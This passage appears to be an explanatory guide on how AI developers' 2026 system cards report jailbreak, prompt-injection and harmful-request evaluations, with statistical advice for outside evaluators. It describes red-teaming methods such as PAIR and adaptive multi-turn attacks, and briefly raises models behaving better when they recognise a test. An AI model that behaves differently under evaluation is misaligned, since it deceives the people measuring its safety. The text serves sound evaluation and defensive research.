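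Model developers test their own products before release and report the results in documents called system cards or model cards. Because they have the models' responses, they could fill in every row of the reporting sheet. Three companies' documents from 2026 differ in how they report results.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) describes its Production Benchmarks as difficult conversations based on real use. The score is the share of responses that don't violate OpenAI's policies. OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models handled poorly, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. It ran these tests without the filters that protect the finished product, so the scores describe the model alone.

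For jailbreaks, OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts about biological, violent and cyber harms, and reported a 95% interval with each score. Attacker models had written the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says this is why those models score lower. The set is therefore a useful test of whether old weaknesses remain, but a biased way to compare Astra with its predecessors. If two equally safe models each failed on 10% of prompts, independently of each other, then on a test containing only prompts that defeated the older model, the older one would have an ASR of 100% and the newer one 10%. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI kept out of Astra's training, which guards against Astra having only learned to resist familiar attacks but doesn't remove this bias.

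The multi-turn test is better for comparing models because its attackers adapt to each model's answers. OpenAI plots the share of cases in which the model withstands all n attempts (1 − ASR@n) for a range of n, so readers can choose the number of attempts that matches the attacker they worry about.

For prompt injection, the card instead reports an average over single queries. By that measure, the new model's resistance to instructions hidden in outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. With a failure rate of 0.21% per query, the model could still fail on up to 19% of attack goals within 100 independent attempts, so this figure is not directly comparable with the multi-turn results.

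The sections on harmful requests and jailbreaks don't give the number of prompts, the sampling settings, the judge model or its error rates. A reader can estimate the number of prompts from an interval, if it comes from the usual formula:

**n ≈ 1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin²**

For example, a refusal rate of 95% with an interval from 93% to 97% would imply about 460 prompts, but no similar calculation gives the judge's error rates.

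OpenAI also cautions that its policies, graders and datasets change, so readers should generally not compare scores across cards. This already applies, because OpenAI published another card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on November 17. OpenAI also changed the Astra card several times in its first month, including to correct health-test scores after finding a misconfigured evaluation. Anyone who quotes a score should give the date they read it.

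#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 1, 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights. Fable has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser ones for approved users. Anthropic promises to state which one it used in each evaluation, and it ran most of the evaluations itself.

The executive summary describes the harmful-request results in words. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful messages "somewhat more often than recent Claude models", did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations, and rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. With the safety instructions that Anthropic adds on its website, the model handled harmful requests better in both single messages and longer conversations. The same weights therefore have several legitimate scores, depending on the system prompt and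 the conversation's length.

"Somewhat more often" could describe a rise from 1% to 2% or from 10% to 13%, so anyone comparing models needs the detailed section, which covers single harmful requests, harmless requests and longer conversations separately. Reporting the decline is still useful, because a headline average could have hidden it behind the low rate of over-refusal. Anthropic also says that figures for other companies' models generally come from those companies' publications or public leaderboards, so comparisons across companies may mix different test conditions. The card no longer covers Anthropic's newest models, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on November 9.

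#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reports the results of automated safety tests as increases or decreases relative to another model, instead of as absolute scores. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, uses this format and states that the results don't come from human evaluation or red teaming. The older *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* uses the same format and lists −3.1% for text safety and −10.4% for unjustified refusals.

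A reported change is convenient for judging whether an update helped or hurt, but readers can't recover the ASR from it. A difference of 3.1 points could separate violation rates of 4% and 0.9%, or of 40% and 36.9%. With 400 independent prompts per model, the margin of error on the difference would be ±2.1 points in the first case and ±6.7 in the second, so only the first difference would be statistically significant.

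### Why researchers take shortcuts

Beyer and colleagues give the case against their own recommendations, and much of it concerns computing power. Attacks that search for a prompt need a lot of computation for every goal. Even PAIR, one of the less demanding ones, can require 60 responses each from the target model, the attacking model and the judge, or about 60,000 passes through the target and attacking models before any judging. Larger prompt sets would slow research and exclude groups with little computing power.

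Small tests can be enough. Fifty prompts were enough to show that attacks tailored to a particular model reach very high ASRs, and 100 carefully chosen questions closely reproduced results on an ability benchmark with more than 15,000. A 50-prompt test can easily detect a large difference, such as an ASR of 90% against 30%, but it is nearly useless for telling 12% from 18%.

Using a subset of prompts also saves less work than it appears to. When each team picks its own subset, the next team has to rerun every earlier method on the new subset to make a fair comparison. Beyer and colleagues argue that this increases the total evaluation work across the field, even though each paper requires less.

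Evaluators keep using old tests so that they can compare results with earlier work. Companies with large internal prompt sets still report results on small public ones, because outside researchers can compare only those. Several companies have built larger over-refusal sets but have not made them public. Continuity and accuracy are easier to reconcile when replacing a judge than when replacing a test, because an evaluator can score the same saved responses with the old judge and a better one and publish both scores.

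Shared software would remove many accidental differences, but researchers often write their own. In the experience of Beyer and colleagues, existing toolkits are inflexible, unreliable and hard to learn, and academic careers don't reward maintaining them. They propose that conferences write mandatory guidelines for this kind of research and that reviewers reject papers that ignore them.

They also consider whether a consistent measure of success is possible. Language is ambiguous, no set of rules covers every case, and automated judges are the only practical way to score responses in bulk. Machine learning has often advanced despite poor metrics. Image generators, for example, improved quickly while researchers criticised the scores used to compare them. This is a good reason not to halt research until the measurements are perfect, but it is little help to a buyer choosing between two models.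 Errors may average out over hundreds of papers, but the buyer depends on one comparison.

A harder objection to answer is that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use. None of the items on the reporting sheet would detect this. Beyer and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to study what happens inside the model as well as its responses.

### What to check first on a small budget

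The easiest check for an outsider with only the published report is whether the two scores used the same prompts, the same number of attempts, comparable settings and the same judge. If they did, the outsider can use the number of prompts to calculate a margin of error within a minute.

The outsider can then ask how uneven the judge would have to be to produce the gap by itself. If both models have the same true rate α, the judge creates an expected gap of

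**(TPR_B − TPR_A) × α + (FPR_B − FPR_A) × (1 − α)**

If α is 10% and the true positive rates are equal, a 6.7-point difference in false positive rates is enough to explain the gap between 18% and 12%. Differences of that size are plausible, so a reader shouldn't rely on a gap this small without error rates for each model.

With access to the saved responses, the best use of a few days is to read them. In the worked example, reading all 120 flagged responses would lower the ASRs to 7.5% for A and 9.0% for B. A would still look safer, because the 13 harmful responses that the judge missed would remain hidden. The evaluator should therefore also read a random sample of the responses that the judge passed, and estimate

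**harmful responses = confirmed flags + passed responses × share of the sample that is harmful**

A sample of 100 from each model would turn up about four harmful responses for A and one for B. The margin for the gap would be about ±5 points after 320 labels, compared with ±11 when the evaluator spent 400 labels on measuring the judge's error rates separately. Most of the extra error came from uncertainty about false alarms in this test, which reading the flagged responses removes. Reading all 800 responses would lower the margin only to about ±4 points.

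Next, the evaluator can score the saved responses again with a second judge or with reworded instructions, which takes little work, and then focus human reading on the categories where the verdicts differ. Maple and colleagues' comparison of the best and average settings also takes almost no extra work if the evaluator saved the results for every setting.

New responses come last because they cost the most. An evaluator who can afford 1,000 could send 50 of the prompts another 20 times each, unaltered and at the product's normal temperature. A goal with a 5% chance of success per attempt would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in those 20 attempts. More repeats are worthwhile if successes appear on many goals that the model had refused, but new prompts are more useful if successes stay on the same few goals.
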